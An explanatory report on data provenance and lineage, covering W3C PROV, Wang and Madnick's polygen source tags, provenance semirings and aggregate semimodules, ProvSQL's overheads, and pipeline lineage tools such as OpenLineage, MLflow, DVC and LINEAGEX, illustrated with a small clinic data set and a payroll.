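# Data provenance and source tagging in analytics and machine learning: why the origin of data is hard to keep through aggregation

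## What records of data origin are and what they are for

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and how people and programs produced its present form. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a standard format for such records. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance broadly enough to cover the making of a web page, a car or a painting. Database researchers began studying the subject seriously in the late 1990s. Buneman and Tan, in *Data Provenance* (2018), trace their interest to biologists on the Human Genome Project, who were building databases of molecular sequences by drawing on other databases and correcting the entries by hand. The biologists kept careful notes of their queries and corrections, but still complained that they were losing track of where their data had come from, because it was hard to extract the history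 of a particular number from the notes.

The problem also arises outside computing. *A survey on provenance* (Herschel, Diestelkämper and Ben Lahmar, 2017) opens with the European food scandal of 2013, when processed products sold as beef turned out to contain horse meat, and vendors and governments began to debate origin labels for ingredients. An origin label is easier to keep on a side of beef than on mince, and data is similarly harder to trace once it has been combined.

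### One small data set, from source to model

Suppose three clinics, A, B and C, each send two patient records to a regional health office. Each record gives the patient's age and number of days in hospital. An analyst at the office puts all six records into one table.

| Record | Clinic | Age | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 60 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 70 | 8 |
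| 5 | C | 50 | 5 |
| 6 | C | 50 | 5 |

Each clinic is a source, meaning the earliest known person, organisation, site or data set that an item of data came from. There may be an earlier origin that nobody knows about, for example if clinic B copied a record from another hospital. The entries in the Clinic column are source tags, which are labels that name the source of an item.

Each file came from one clinic, so the origin of every record was obvious before the analyst built the table. The Clinic column keeps that information in the table. If the analyst deletes the column, all six records remain, but the table no longer shows which clinic supplied them. Clinic A could probably still pick out its own patients, but an outsider could not. A source tag is not enough to identify a single record, since records 5 and 6 have the same clinic, age and stay and differ only in record number.

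The office then publishes one figure: patients stayed five days on average. A reader who knows that there were six patients can work out only that they spent 30 days in hospital in total. If the office printed the clinics' names under the figure, the reader would know who supplied data, but not that clinic B's patients stayed longer (six days on average, against four at clinic A). Readers with outside knowledge can deduce more. If clinics A and B share their figures, they can account for 20 of the 30 days and deduce that clinic C's two patients stayed ten days in total.

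Last, the office trains a model: a program fits a formula to the records so that staff can predict the stay of a new patient. The simplest choice is a straight line, and the line that fits these six records best (by the usual method of least squares) is

expected days = 0.14 × age − 2.

For a 60-year-old this gives 6.4 days. The model keeps only two numbers, 0.14 and −2, from the six patients and three clinics. Such numbers are called parameters, or weights. Some language models now have a trillion of them, but having more does not bring the tags back. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's parameters do not by default link back to the training data, and *DebugLM* (2026) also locates the loss at the step where training compresses the data into weights.

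### Merging and aggregation

The analyst did two different kinds of thing to the records. Merging combines records from several sources into one collection, in which each record remains a separate item; the six-row table is a merge. Aggregation computes one result, such as a sum, an average or a model parameter, from many records. A merge loses the origin of a record only if someone fails to keep the tag. With aggregation the loss is in the arithmetic, because many different inputs give the same output:

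- 2, 6, 4, 8, 5 and 5 add up to 30, and their average is 5.
- 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9 add up to 30, and their average is 5.

In the first group, most patients go home after about five days. In the second, half leave after one day and half stay for nine. A health office would plan its beds differently for the two groups, but the average does not distinguish them. Even the six individual values would not be enough to restore the tags. If clinics A and B exchanged their records, the values and the average would not change, but clinic A would now have the long stays.

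Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows*, draw a similar distinction between discrete data, whose items keep an identity as they move, and "liquid" data, which mix like money paid into a shared account. With liquid data, it is still possible to record how much each source contributed. Clinic A contributed 8 days to the total of 30, clinic B 12 and clinic C 10, although no particular day in the total belongs to any of them. But someone has to record those amounts while the separate figures are still available.

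Results other than sums also have this property. *Data Provenance Aggregation and Structural Descriptors for Query-Template Identification* (Pintor, Costa and Moreira, 2026) gives an example of two queries on a small database of customers and orders that both return the single word "Open". One query gets its answer from an order placed by the first customer, and the other combines the second customer's entry with that customer's order, so the queries have no input record in common. The origin of a result like this must therefore be stored alongside the result if it is to be known later, and database researchers have worked out rules for combining the tags of the inputs.

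### What goes into the record

Authors define "provenance" and "lineage" differently. Hohensinner and colleagues use "provenance" for the origin and creation of data and "lineage" for their transformation over time, and regard it as a mistake to use the words interchangeably. Kosyfaki and colleagues treat the two as synonyms. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) first does the same, then also uses "lineage" more narrowly for one formal kind of provenance, the set of input records that contributed to a given output record. Pintor and colleagues use the narrower sense. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), provenance includes lineage as well as ownership, custody and legal rights.

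This report's usage is close to that last one. Provenance is the whole record of where data came from and how they were made, and lineage is the part that lists the steps and inputs between a source and a result. For the published average, the lineage is the six records, the merge and the calculation. The terms on which clinic B released its data are part of the provenance but not the lineage.

A record also has a granularity, the level at which it gives origin: data set, column, row or single value. "This table came from three clinics" describes a data set, while the Clinic column gives the origin of each row. If the office had taken the ages from a population register and only the stays from the clinics, a tag on each row would be wrong for half of the row's contents, and the office would need to tag columns or single values. For text, Hohensinner and colleagues list levels from the open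 web down through data sets, documents and sentences to tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

More detailed provenance records take more resources to keep. Kosyfaki and colleagues estimate that a system handling a million events per second would create 3.6 billion provenance entries an hour for the incoming data alone. Buneman and Tan observe that people in the field generally believe that collecting more provenance is better, but that nobody can collect all of it. How much is enough depends on what someone will later ask. For a sales figure in a company's earnings report, the source data and the program that produced the report will probably be enough. If regional offices calculated intermediate totals first, explaining the figure may also require their programs.

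### The W3C PROV model

PROV is W3C's attempt to let systems with different internal records exchange them. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a table or a report. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. In PROV's notation, the history of the published average looks like this:

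```
used(averaging, table, -)
wasGeneratedBy(report, averaging, -)
wasAssociatedWith(averaging, analyst, -)
wasDerivedFrom(report, table)
```

In words, the averaging used the table and generated the report, the analyst had a role in the averaging, and the report derives from the table. The dashes stand for optional details, such as the time, that the writer left out.

The distinction between merging and aggregation also applies in PROV, which has a kind of entity called a collection, whose members are entities with their own provenance. W3C's example is an archive of documents. The clinics' table can be a collection, and the statement `hadMember(table, record3)` then links it to record 3 and whatever the office recorded about that record, including its source, clinic B. The average has no members, so a reader can trace it to the clinics only through the table, and only if the office kept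 the table and its tags.

The last of the four statements, that one entity derives from another, does not follow from the others. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. The activity used that paint, but few people would say that the painting derives from it. W3C therefore requires that one entity have some influence on the other, but does not specify how to establish that influence. In practice, whoever writes the record asserts it. PROV also lets users group statements into a named set, called a bundle, so that they can record who made the statements and when.

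### Four questions about one clinic

People who ask about the origin of data may want to know where an item came from, how a result was derived from it, whether the item changed the result, or what share of the value its source deserves. Clinic C is a good case for testing whether these questions are separate.

The tags on records 5 and 6 show where the records came from, but not what the office did with them next. It might have set both aside as incomplete. The lineage of the average shows that the office used all six records, including clinic C's.

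A source can be in the lineage of a result without having affected it. Removing clinic C's two records leaves four that add up to 20 days, so the average is still five, and the fitted line also stays exactly the same. Removing clinic A instead raises the average to 5.5 days, and removing clinic B lowers it to 4.5. Cheney and colleagues give an example from an ordinary database query, a search for travel agencies that offer boat tours. One agency offers two, and both tours are in the lineage of its entry in the list, though either alone would have put it there. A source's effect also depends on which result is considered. Removing clinic A changes the average by half a day, but changes the model's prediction for a 50-year-old by less than a fifth of a day.

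A contributor's influence on a result does not determine the worth of its data either. Clinic A lowered the average by half a day, but whether that helped anyone depends on the region's true average and on what the office does with the figure. Clinic C's records did not change the average, but they would have raised it from 4 to 4.5 days if clinic B had stayed out. Its data may therefore still have value, because its effect depends on who else takes part. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, accounts for this by averaging the value each contributor adds over all the orders in which contributors could join. Pintor and colleagues explicitly distinguish such values from provenance, because the values measure how much each input contributes, whereas provenance records how the result came about.

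Other grounds for credit are possible. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the use of a creator's data, the similarity of the data to a model's output, and causal influence on that output. If credit depends on use, clinic C earns credit even for records that changed nothing. *ANML* (2026) distinguishes between who contributed good data and whose data mattered to the final model, and treats both kinds of information as useful for a fair settlement. The parties have to agree on a rule, because no calculation on the six records can determine which one to use.

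The questions also call for different kinds of evidence. One can look up origin and derivation if somebody recorded them, but one usually has to estimate influence on a trained model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction with the phrase "attribution is not provenance". A query over named records has a definite answer, while a method that works out from a model's weights which inputs mattered yields an inference about the model. (In PROV, "attribution" instead means naming the agent responsible for an entity.) With six records, one can redo the sum without clinic C, but retraining a large model without one of its sources is much harder.

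The questions that need answers depend on the use. Checking an error requires tracing the data backwards. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger who suspects a mistake in a newspaper's crime chart traces its data back through figures grouped by region to a government data set. Complying with a licence requires knowing the source and its terms, whether or not the data had any effect. Deleting data requires tracing it forwards from the source to every table, figure and model that its records reached. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that traces records in both directions.

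People have managed to pay contributors without answering all four questions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books that the AI company Anthropic had downloaded, the parties settled for $1.5 billion. Darapaneni and colleagues report that this came to about $3,000 per work for roughly 480,000 works, and that the settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated data sets. Paying per work requires a list of the works, but not an estimate of how each book affected a model.

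## Source tags when tables are merged and summed

Even a plain list of contributors, like the one behind the Anthropic settlement, is hard to keep correct while a database combines and filters tables. Wang and Madnick (1990), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a method for keeping such a list correct in *A Polygen Model for Heterogeneous Database Systems*. At the time, designers of systems that query several databases at once were trying to hide where data came from, so that every answer would look as if it came from a single database. Wang and Madnick reported from field studies that users liked the simplicity of asking one question but also wanted to know the source of each piece of data in the answer. The researchers surveyed more than forty commercial American systems and found none that kept this information.

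### The polygen model

In the polygen model (from *poly*, many, and *gen*, source), each cell of a table holds a value and two sets of database names. One set lists the originating sources, which are the databases the value came from. The other lists the intermediate sources, which are the databases whose data was used to select the value.

The worked example is a request from a journalist at *ComputerWorld*, who wanted the names of chief executives with an MBA from a leading graduate school. An Alumni Database had degrees and careers, and a Company Database had firms and their chief executives. A Placement Database, which recorded students' job interviews, had its own list of companies. The system goes through these steps:

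1. It selects the alumni with an MBA, of whom there are five. Every cell has the Alumni Database as its originating source, and the intermediate sets are empty.
2. It joins these people to their career records, to find the organisations where they work.
3. It merges the company lists of all three databases into one table.
4. It joins the alumni to that table by company name, and keeps the rows in which the alumnus and the chief executive have the same name.

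Three rows remain, for Bob Swanson of Genentech, John Reed of Citicorp, and the paper's co-author Stu Madnick, listed as chief executive of a hotel called Langley Castle. The tags on two of the rows are as follows.

| Value | Originating sources | Intermediate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Genentech | Alumni, Company | Alumni, Company |
| Bob Swanson | Company | Alumni, Company |
| Citicorp | Alumni, Placement, Company | Alumni, Placement, Company |
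| John Reed | Company | Alumni, Placement, Company |

When a row occurs in both tables of a union, the system keeps one copy of the row and combines the tags from both copies, cell by cell. Citicorp is in all three company lists, so a similar rule for matching cells gives it three originating sources.

The rule for selection applies whenever the system keeps a row because of a comparison between two of its cells, *x* and *y*. It leaves the values and originating sources alone, but changes the intermediate sources of every cell *w* in the row:

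new intermediate(*w*) = old intermediate(*w*) ∪ originating(*x*) ∪ originating(*y*)

Bob Swanson's name as chief executive comes only from the Company Database. The system selected it by comparing it with a name in the Alumni Database, so the Alumni Database becomes an intermediate source. To subtract one table from another, the system has to check each remaining row against the whole subtracted table, so it adds all of that table's sources to every remaining cell.

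In a companion paper, *A Source Tagging Theory for Heterogeneous Database Systems* (1990), Wang and Madnick gave several uses for the tags. Readers could judge how credible a value was and reconcile sources that disagreed, and system designers could work out what to charge for access.

### What a set of names leaves out

John Reed's tags list the Placement Database as an intermediate source, although it had no information about who ran Citicorp or who held an MBA. It is listed only because it also contained Citicorp, and the company's name was used in a comparison. After a single query to three databases, every cell in the Citicorp row is tagged with all three. The rules only add names, except that a merge discards the tags of blank cells. In a company that routinely joins a hundred tables, many cells could end up with the same hundred names, which would make the tags useless even though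 they were correct.

The sets also do not record how much each source contributed. The model's six basic operations do not include a sum, but the obvious extension would tag the clinics' total of 30 days with {A, B, C}. The tag would be the same whether clinic A had contributed 29 of the days or none.

The method also rests on large assumptions. Wang and Madnick assume that the system already knows that "IBM" and "I.B.M." are one company and how to convert between currencies, and they set aside what to do when two databases give different values for the same cell. If the John Reed in the Alumni Database were a different John Reed, the system would return the same row with the same tags, so a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the tags. The tags also trace data back only as far as the databases, because the system attaches them after retrieving the data.

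### Where, why and how

One polygen set records where a value was copied from, and the other records the data that led to its selection. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) drew a similar distinction in *Why and Where* and gave it the names that database researchers still use. Where-provenance is the location in the source data from which a value was extracted. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the value's presence in the result. Cheney and colleagues find that originating tags follow much the same rules as where-provenance, though the polygen model as a whole does not fit neatly into the later categories.

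The earlier search for agencies with boat tours shows the difference. One table lists agencies and phone numbers, and another lists tours. One agency, BayTours, has two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. Here *a* stands for the BayTours row in the agency table, and *s* and *m* stand for the Santa Cruz and Monterey tours.

- The where-provenance of the phone number in the answer is the phone cell of row *a*.
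- The why-provenance of the answer is two sets of rows, {*a*, *s*} and {*a*, *m*}. Each is a witness, meaning that its rows are enough on their own to put BayTours in the answer.
- The how-provenance is the formula *a·s* + *a·m*.

In this case the formula gives no more information than the two witnesses, but it does for another of the survey's queries, which lists the cities each agency serves, including its home city. BayTours (row *a*) has its office in San Francisco and runs a cable-car tour there (row *c*). The formula for its San Francisco entry is *a*² + *a·c*, where the square shows that the query used the agency's row twice, a detail missing from the witnesses {*a*} and {*a*, *c*}.

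All three kinds of provenance can depend on how someone wrote the query. The agency's name is in both tables, so an analyst can take it from either and get the same answer, but the where-provenance of the name will differ. If the two tables belonged to different companies and credit followed where-provenance, the analyst's choice of column would decide who got the credit. One way to avoid this dependence is to keep only the minimal witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness, because they are the same for all equivalent versions of a query. DBNotes, an experimental system, instead collects the tags that any equivalent version would have produced.

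### Plus and times

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced how-provenance formulas. In these formulas, plus means that either input would do, and times means that the query needs both. The symbol 0 marks absent data, and 1 marks data that are always available.

A semiring is a collection of tags with an addition and a multiplication that behave like those of the whole numbers. For example, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times 0 is 0. Subtraction and division need not exist. The whole numbers form a semiring, and so do the values true and false, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. Green and colleagues showed that database researchers had been using the same calculation with different semirings for several problems, including duplicate rows and uncertain data. A database can therefore store one formula and let users decide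 later which values to put into it.

The staff list of an imaginary intelligence agency, which Senellart (2024), in *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory*, uses as a running example, shows what this makes possible. Suppose that someone asks which cities have at least two staff. Paris has three: Dave, Magdalen and Nancy. Any two of them are enough to put Paris on the list, so its formula is

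*d·m* + *m·n* + *d·n*

Setting each person's tag to 1 makes the expression equal 3, the number of pairs. If the agency deletes Magdalen's record, *m* becomes 0, *d·n* remains, and Paris stays on the list.

The formula also gives the security clearance a reader needs. Dave's record is confidential, Magdalen's is top secret and Nancy's is restricted, the lowest of the three levels. Seeing a pair requires the higher of its two clearances, so times becomes "maximum". Any one pair is enough, so plus becomes "minimum". The result is confidential, the clearance needed for the pair of Dave and Nancy.

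Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, put probabilities on the same rows: 0.3 for Dave, 0.8 for Nancy and certainty for Magdalen. Paris then belongs on the list unless Dave's and Nancy's rows are both false, which gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. (Adding and multiplying the probabilities directly would give a wrong answer, because the pairs have people in common.)

This works because substituting values before running the query gives the same result as substituting them afterwards. In technical terms, the query commutes with homomorphisms, which are substitutions that preserve addition and multiplication. Green and colleagues proved this for queries that select rows, join or merge tables, and drop columns. One can therefore see how removing a record would affect the result by changing the formula instead of rerunning the query.

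### Why a tag on the row cannot describe a total

Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, asked whether totals could have such formulas too. Their example is a small payroll.

| Employee | Department | Salary | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁ | 20 | p₁ |
| 2 | d₁ | 10 | p₂ |
| 3 | d₁ | 15 | p₃ |
| 4 | d₂ | 10 | r₁ |
| 5 | d₂ | 15 | r₂ |

Tagging a list of departments is simple. Department d₁ gets the tag p₁ + p₂ + p₃ and stays on the list as long as at least one of its employees remains. Tagging salary totals is harder. The total for d₁ is 45, but if employee 3 leaves, the row "d₁, 45" should be replaced by "d₁, 30" rather than kept with a shorter tag. To allow for every possible deletion, the result would need a row for every possible total, each with a tag showing which employees are present and which are absent.

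| Total | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1, 2, 3 | none |
| 35 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 25 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| 15 | 3 | 1, 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1, 3 |

Plus and times cannot express the last column. Amsterdamer and colleagues proved this for any method that gives the ordinary answer on ordinary data and gives the same result whether values are substituted before or after the query. Their proof uses the maximum of two rows, one with value 10 and tag *x*, the other with value 20 and tag *y*. If someone deletes the second row, the maximum is 10, so the result must include a row for 10 whose tag is some formula in *x* and *y*. That formula must be true when only *x* is present and false when both are present, since the maximum is then 20. But adding data can never turn a formula made only of plus and times from true to false, so no such formula exists. The same holds for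 minimum and sum.

Adding an operation that means "absent" would avoid the theorem, but the number of possible totals could then make the result too large. Three employees can give seven totals, and *n* employees can give 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a billion for a department of 30. That is the worst case, and 30 people on identical pay would give only 30 totals, but real salaries vary. Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore added a third condition, that the result and its tags may grow only polynomially with the database.

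### Attaching the tag to the value

Their solution was to put tags inside the cell that holds the total. Suppose for a moment that each tag is a number saying how many times its row occurs. The total for d₁ is then p₁ × 20 + p₂ × 10 + p₃ × 15, and if the rows occur two, three and one times it comes to 85. If the tags do not yet have values, nobody can carry out the multiplication, but one can still write it down. Amsterdamer and colleagues use the sign ⊗ for a multiplication left undone:

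p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15

The term p₁⊗20 means that the row with tag p₁ contributed 20. To remove employee 3, set p₃ to 0 and the other tags to 1:

1⊗20 + 1⊗10 + 0⊗15 = 1⊗30

The total is now 30. The three terms contain everything in the seven-row table.

Expressions like this form a semimodule, a looser relative of the vector spaces of linear algebra. There, one can add vectors and multiply them by numbers. Here, the values take the place of the vectors and the tags take the place of the numbers, and neither has to allow subtraction. The main laws are:

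- *k*⊗(*a* + *b*) = *k*⊗*a* + *k*⊗*b*
- (*k* + *l*)⊗*a* = *k*⊗*a* + *l*⊗*a*
- 0⊗*a* = 0

The first law supplies the amounts that a set of names leaves out. If the regional health office gives both records from a clinic the same tag, the total stay is A⊗2 + A⊗6 + B⊗4 + B⊗8 + C⊗5 + C⊗5, which shortens to

A⊗8 + B⊗12 + C⊗10

To calculate an average, the office needs a second expression for the number of patients, A⊗2 + B⊗2 + C⊗2. With A set to 0, the two expressions give 22 days and four patients, or 5.5 days per patient, the same result as deleting clinic A's records and recalculating. For sums and averages, the office can therefore use the expressions to see both how it derived the result and whether a given source changed it.

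The same technique also works for the office's straight-line model. A least-squares line depends only on the number of records and the sums of the ages, the stays, the squared ages, and the products of age and stay. If the office keeps an expression for each of these, it can set A to 0 and get the line for clinics B and C, roughly 0.137 × age − 1.68, without seeing a patient record. Large language models do not reduce to a few sums in this way.

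A department's row also needs a tag to show whether the department is in the result. If each of three employees counts as 1, the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ is 3, as if the department occurred three times. Amsterdamer and colleagues therefore introduce an operation δ, which leaves 0 unchanged and turns any positive count into 1. The row gets the tag δ(p₁ + p₂ + p₃), and the total in the row keeps its separate expression.

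### Minimum and sum

The lowest salary in the department has an expression of the same shape:

p₁⊗20 min p₂⊗10 min p₃⊗15

However, while 20 is employee 1's part of the result in a sum, here it is only a candidate for the minimum. Removing employee 1 doesn't change the minimum, but removing employee 2 raises it from 10 to 15.

Minimum and sum also need different kinds of tags. Tags that record only whether a row is present are enough for minimum and maximum, but a sum needs tags that can count. Suppose that two rows each have the value 2 and the tag true, and that "true or true" is true. By the second law, true⊗2 + true⊗2 equals (true or true)⊗2, which is true⊗2. By the first law, it equals true⊗(2 + 2), which is true⊗4. The two results must be equal, so 2 and 4 can no longer be told apart. With minimum in place of addition, both laws give true⊗2, because the minimum of 2 and 2 is 2.

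Polygen sets have a more basic problem with totals than the missing amounts. Combining a set of source names with itself gives the same set, just as "true or true" is true. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that tags with this property cannot carry sums reliably, so pairing each value with a set of names would not be enough.

Security levels have the same problem. In one of their examples, a reader with top-secret clearance should see a total of 70, but the algebra treats 70 and 40 as equal when the tags are plain security levels. They fix this with tags that combine a level with a count. The total becomes T⊗30 + S⊗40, where T is top secret and S is secret, so a reader with top-secret clearance sees 70 and a reader with secret clearance sees 40.

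### When a later step compares two totals

Totals are often the input to another step. Suppose the company wants to list d₁ only if its salaries add up to more than those of d₂. The totals are currently 45 and 25, so d₁ is listed. If employee 1 leaves, both totals are 25 and d₁ should drop off the list. The comparison can't be decided until the tags have values.

Amsterdamer and colleagues leave the row in the result and multiply its tag by the whole undecided comparison:

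[p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15 > r₁⊗10 + r₂⊗15]

The bracket acts as an ordinary tag until someone supplies values, and then it becomes 1 or 0. Later steps can use it inside larger expressions, and their size stays polynomial. The bracket is accurate but little more than a restatement of the question, so a reader still has to work out which employees keep d₁ on the list.

For years, ProvSQL, the system behind the probability example, could store and display such brackets but not evaluate them. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to turn them into formulas of ordinary tags. HAVING is the part of SQL, the standard database language, that keeps only the groups whose total or count passes a test. The method applies this test to every combination of rows that might be present and adds up the tags of the combinations that pass. It uses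 monus, a form of subtraction that stops at zero, to express that the other rows are absent.

In one example, three rows have the values 3, 2 and 2, and the group stays if its sum is at least 5. The combinations that pass are rows 1 and 2, rows 1 and 3, and all three. The combined formula simplifies to *x*₁·(*x*₂ + *x*₃), which is more informative than a bracket because it shows that the group needs row 1 and at least one of the others.

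Going through every combination brings back the exponential growth that the semimodule avoided. Sen and colleagues prove that, for some queries, even deciding whether a group could ever pass is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. They also identify tests that are quick for suitable kinds of tag, including tests on a minimum or maximum, a count against a small fixed number, and a sum in which no value is tiny compared with the threshold.

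They tried the method on about 1.57 million objects that an image-recognition program found in 239,377 pictures, asking for the pictures with at least *k* refrigerators. Computing the provenance took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds for every *k* from 0 to 15. An older workaround, which joins the table to itself once for each refrigerator, was faster for small *k* but took 106 times as long at *k* = 15. The test was easy in one respect, because no picture had more than 13 refrigerators and so there were at most 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations to check for each. Enumerating the combinations would be infeasible for the payroll of a department with 200 employees, so that query would have to be one of the quick cases.

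### ProvSQL and its overheads

ProvSQL is a free extension to the PostgreSQL database system. Its developers began work in 2016, after failing to find any maintained software that implemented provenance semirings. ProvSQL gives each row of a tracked table a random identifier and rewrites users' queries so that the database calculates the tags along with the result.

Formulas can become exponentially long when multiplied out. ProvSQL avoids this by storing them as a circuit, a network in which each step appears once and later results point to it. The circuit still needs one entry for every row and one for every operation, and Senellart describes three ways of storing it. Keeping it in a database table turned every query into a batch of updates. Shared memory was faster, but it was limited in size and did not survive a failure. The current version uses files on disk, outside the database.

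Sen, Maniu and Senellart measured the overhead of tracking provenance with TPC-H, a standard test set of business queries, on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes. A set of 18 queries without totals took about two to three times as long with tracking, and the ratio stayed nearly constant as the database grew. The overhead was less predictable for queries with totals. Two queries with one or two aggregates each had overheads of up to nearly four times, while a query that computes eight aggregates over the largest table ran out of memory on any database above 2 gigabytes, on a computer with 64 gigabytes. Only six of the 22 TPC-H queries ran unaltered in ProvSQL. All six involve aggregation, and the two rival systems, GProM and MayBMS, could run none of them.

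These results fit the theory, in which the expression for a total has a term for each input row. The record for a single total can therefore be as long as the column that was summed. That is much smaller than 2ⁿ, but the total of a national payroll would still need millions of terms.

The simplest way to summarise an expression is to use coarser tags, as with the clinics. Replacing each row's tag with its source's tag is a substitution like any other, so the result is the same as if the rows had carried source tags from the start. The expression then has one term per source, however many rows there are, but nobody can use it to remove a single row. For formulas without totals, keeping only the minimal witnesses also saves space. Cheney and colleagues mention other research on compressing or approximating provenance. They also describe a "lazy" alternative, which stores nothing extra and works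 out the provenance from the source data when someone asks for it. This adds no work when the query runs, but it fails if the source data are no longer available.

Some common operations still lose source information. According to the developers' guide, ProvSQL's *Aggregation Provenance*, multiplying a total by 2 turns it into a plain number with no expression attached. The guide describes this loss as unavoidable, which seems too pessimistic for doubling, because the expression p₁⊗40 + p₂⊗20 + p₃⊗30 would describe the doubled payroll correctly. Squaring the total would be harder. The row keeps its tag in such cases, according to the user manual, ProvSQL's *Aggregation and Grouping*, so an analyst who converts the clinics' total from days to hours would still know which records went into it, but not how much each contributed. ProvSQL also does not support the SQL commands that produce subtotals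 and grand totals in one report. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues exclude queries that aggregate totals a second time, which is how many organisations build regional and national figures.

*A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) presents a method that, like ProvSQL, produces semimodule expressions for counts, sums, minimums and maximums. The method does not depend on a particular database system. ProvSQL can also calculate Shapley values for individual rows from the formulas it stores.

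### What the expression discloses

The expression p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15 reveals the three salaries that a plain total of 45 would hide. Replacing the tags with meaningless codes helps little if colleagues can guess who earns 20. ProvSQL stores each contributed value in the circuit next to its row's identifier. The circuit files are normally append-only, so a salary deleted from the payroll table would presumably remain in them until someone cleaned them up.

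Source-level tags reduce the problem, since A⊗8 shows only that clinic A's patients stayed a total of eight days. But if a clinic sent only one record, its subtotal is that patient's stay. The owner could also keep the expression private and answer questions about it, such as what the payroll would be without employee 3. But anyone who knows the total is 45 and learns that the answer is 30 can work out that employee 3 earns 15.

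## Recording lineage in working data pipelines

Provenance expressions work when one database system calculates the tags along with the answers. In a large organisation, data usually moves through a pipeline, a series of programs that each read what earlier ones wrote. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, collected 50 pipeline scripts in use at Microsoft, written in SQL, Python and C#. The most output columns in a single script was 391. No single system controls every step of such a pipeline, so organisations collect lineage by watching the programs run or by reading their code.

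How much they learn depends on the granularity. Suppose the regional health office keeps its six patient records in a table called `stays`. A second table, `clinics`, puts clinics A and B in the north and clinic C in the south. An analyst wants the total days in hospital for patients aged 50 or over in each region:

```
CREATE TABLE summary AS
SELECT c.region, SUM(s.days) AS total_days
FROM stays s JOIN clinics c ON s.clinic = c.clinic
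WHERE s.age >= 50
GROUP BY c.region
```

The answer is 14 days for the north (records 2 and 4) and 10 for the south (records 5 and 6).

| Level | What the lineage contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data set | `summary` comes from `stays` and `clinics` | Which columns and records mattered |
| Column | `total_days` adds up `stays.days`, and `region` copies `clinics.region`. The age and clinic columns affected which records counted and where | Which records and clinics were behind each total |
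| Row | North: records 2 and 4, and the rows for clinics A and B. South: records 5 and 6, and the row for clinic C | The calculation, and the records that the query left out |

Row lineage is the most detailed of the three, but the other two are still needed. Suppose the age in record 3 should have been 54, not 40. Correcting it would raise the northern total to 18. Record 3 is not in the row lineage of either total, so nobody tracing the 14 days back to their inputs would find the mistake. Column lineage would at least point to the age column.

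### Data sets and jobs

OpenLineage is an open standard for exchanging lineage records between programs. Its *Object Model* has three main parts: data sets, jobs and runs. A job is a defined piece of work, such as a query that a scheduler repeats every night, and a run is one execution of it. When a run starts, the program sends a run event with the job's name and a unique identifier for the run. It sends another when the run finishes or fails. These events can list the data sets that the run read and wrote, and can include details such as the text of the query. A server then builds a graph by connecting jobs whose events list the same data set.

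The standard assumes that every input to a job contributed to every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that copies table A to table C and table B to table D. The event makes it look as if A also went into D, and B into C. A job that copied ten tables this way would appear to have 100 connections, 90 of them false. Obuchowski and colleagues, who work on OpenLineage, have proposed an addition that would let a program list the real connections.

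An event also identifies a table by its name, but the table's contents can change while its name stays the same. Version records address this problem. MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, can record a data set's name, source, column types and summary statistics. It also records a digest, a short code calculated from the data. In an example from MLflow's documentation, a table of 4,898 wines has the digest 2a1e42c4.

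Much of this record depends on what the user supplies. In the same example, one line of code logs the data set and another trains the model, and the two lines can use different data. If the user does not name a source, MLflow records the location of the code instead. Databricks' *Log Inputs* warns that the source may not exactly reproduce the data set if someone changed the data before logging it.

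DVC (Data Version Control), a free tool used with the code-versioning program Git, keeps the data as well as its description. It stores each version of a file under a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents, and Git keeps a small text file containing that hash. For a pipeline, DVC also records the hashes of each step's inputs and outputs. An analyst can go back to last year's program and retrieve the data that went with it, unless someone has deleted that data from the store.

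### Columns

Column lineage usually comes from the text of a query, which a program can analyse without reading any data. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) describes a tool that turns a query into a tree of operations and works upwards from the source tables. It separates columns that contribute values to the output from columns that the query only refers to, for example in a filter. This resembles the distinction between where- and why-provenance.

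Lineage is hard to extract from queries because they often leave out information. In SQL, `SELECT *` means "take every column", and a program can list those columns only if it knows what the table contains. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an online shop plans to change the column that records which web page a customer visited. An existing tool, SQLLineage, could not expand the star in one query and listed four columns that did not exist in a second table. LINEAGEX postpones such a query until it has processed the queries that created the tables involved.

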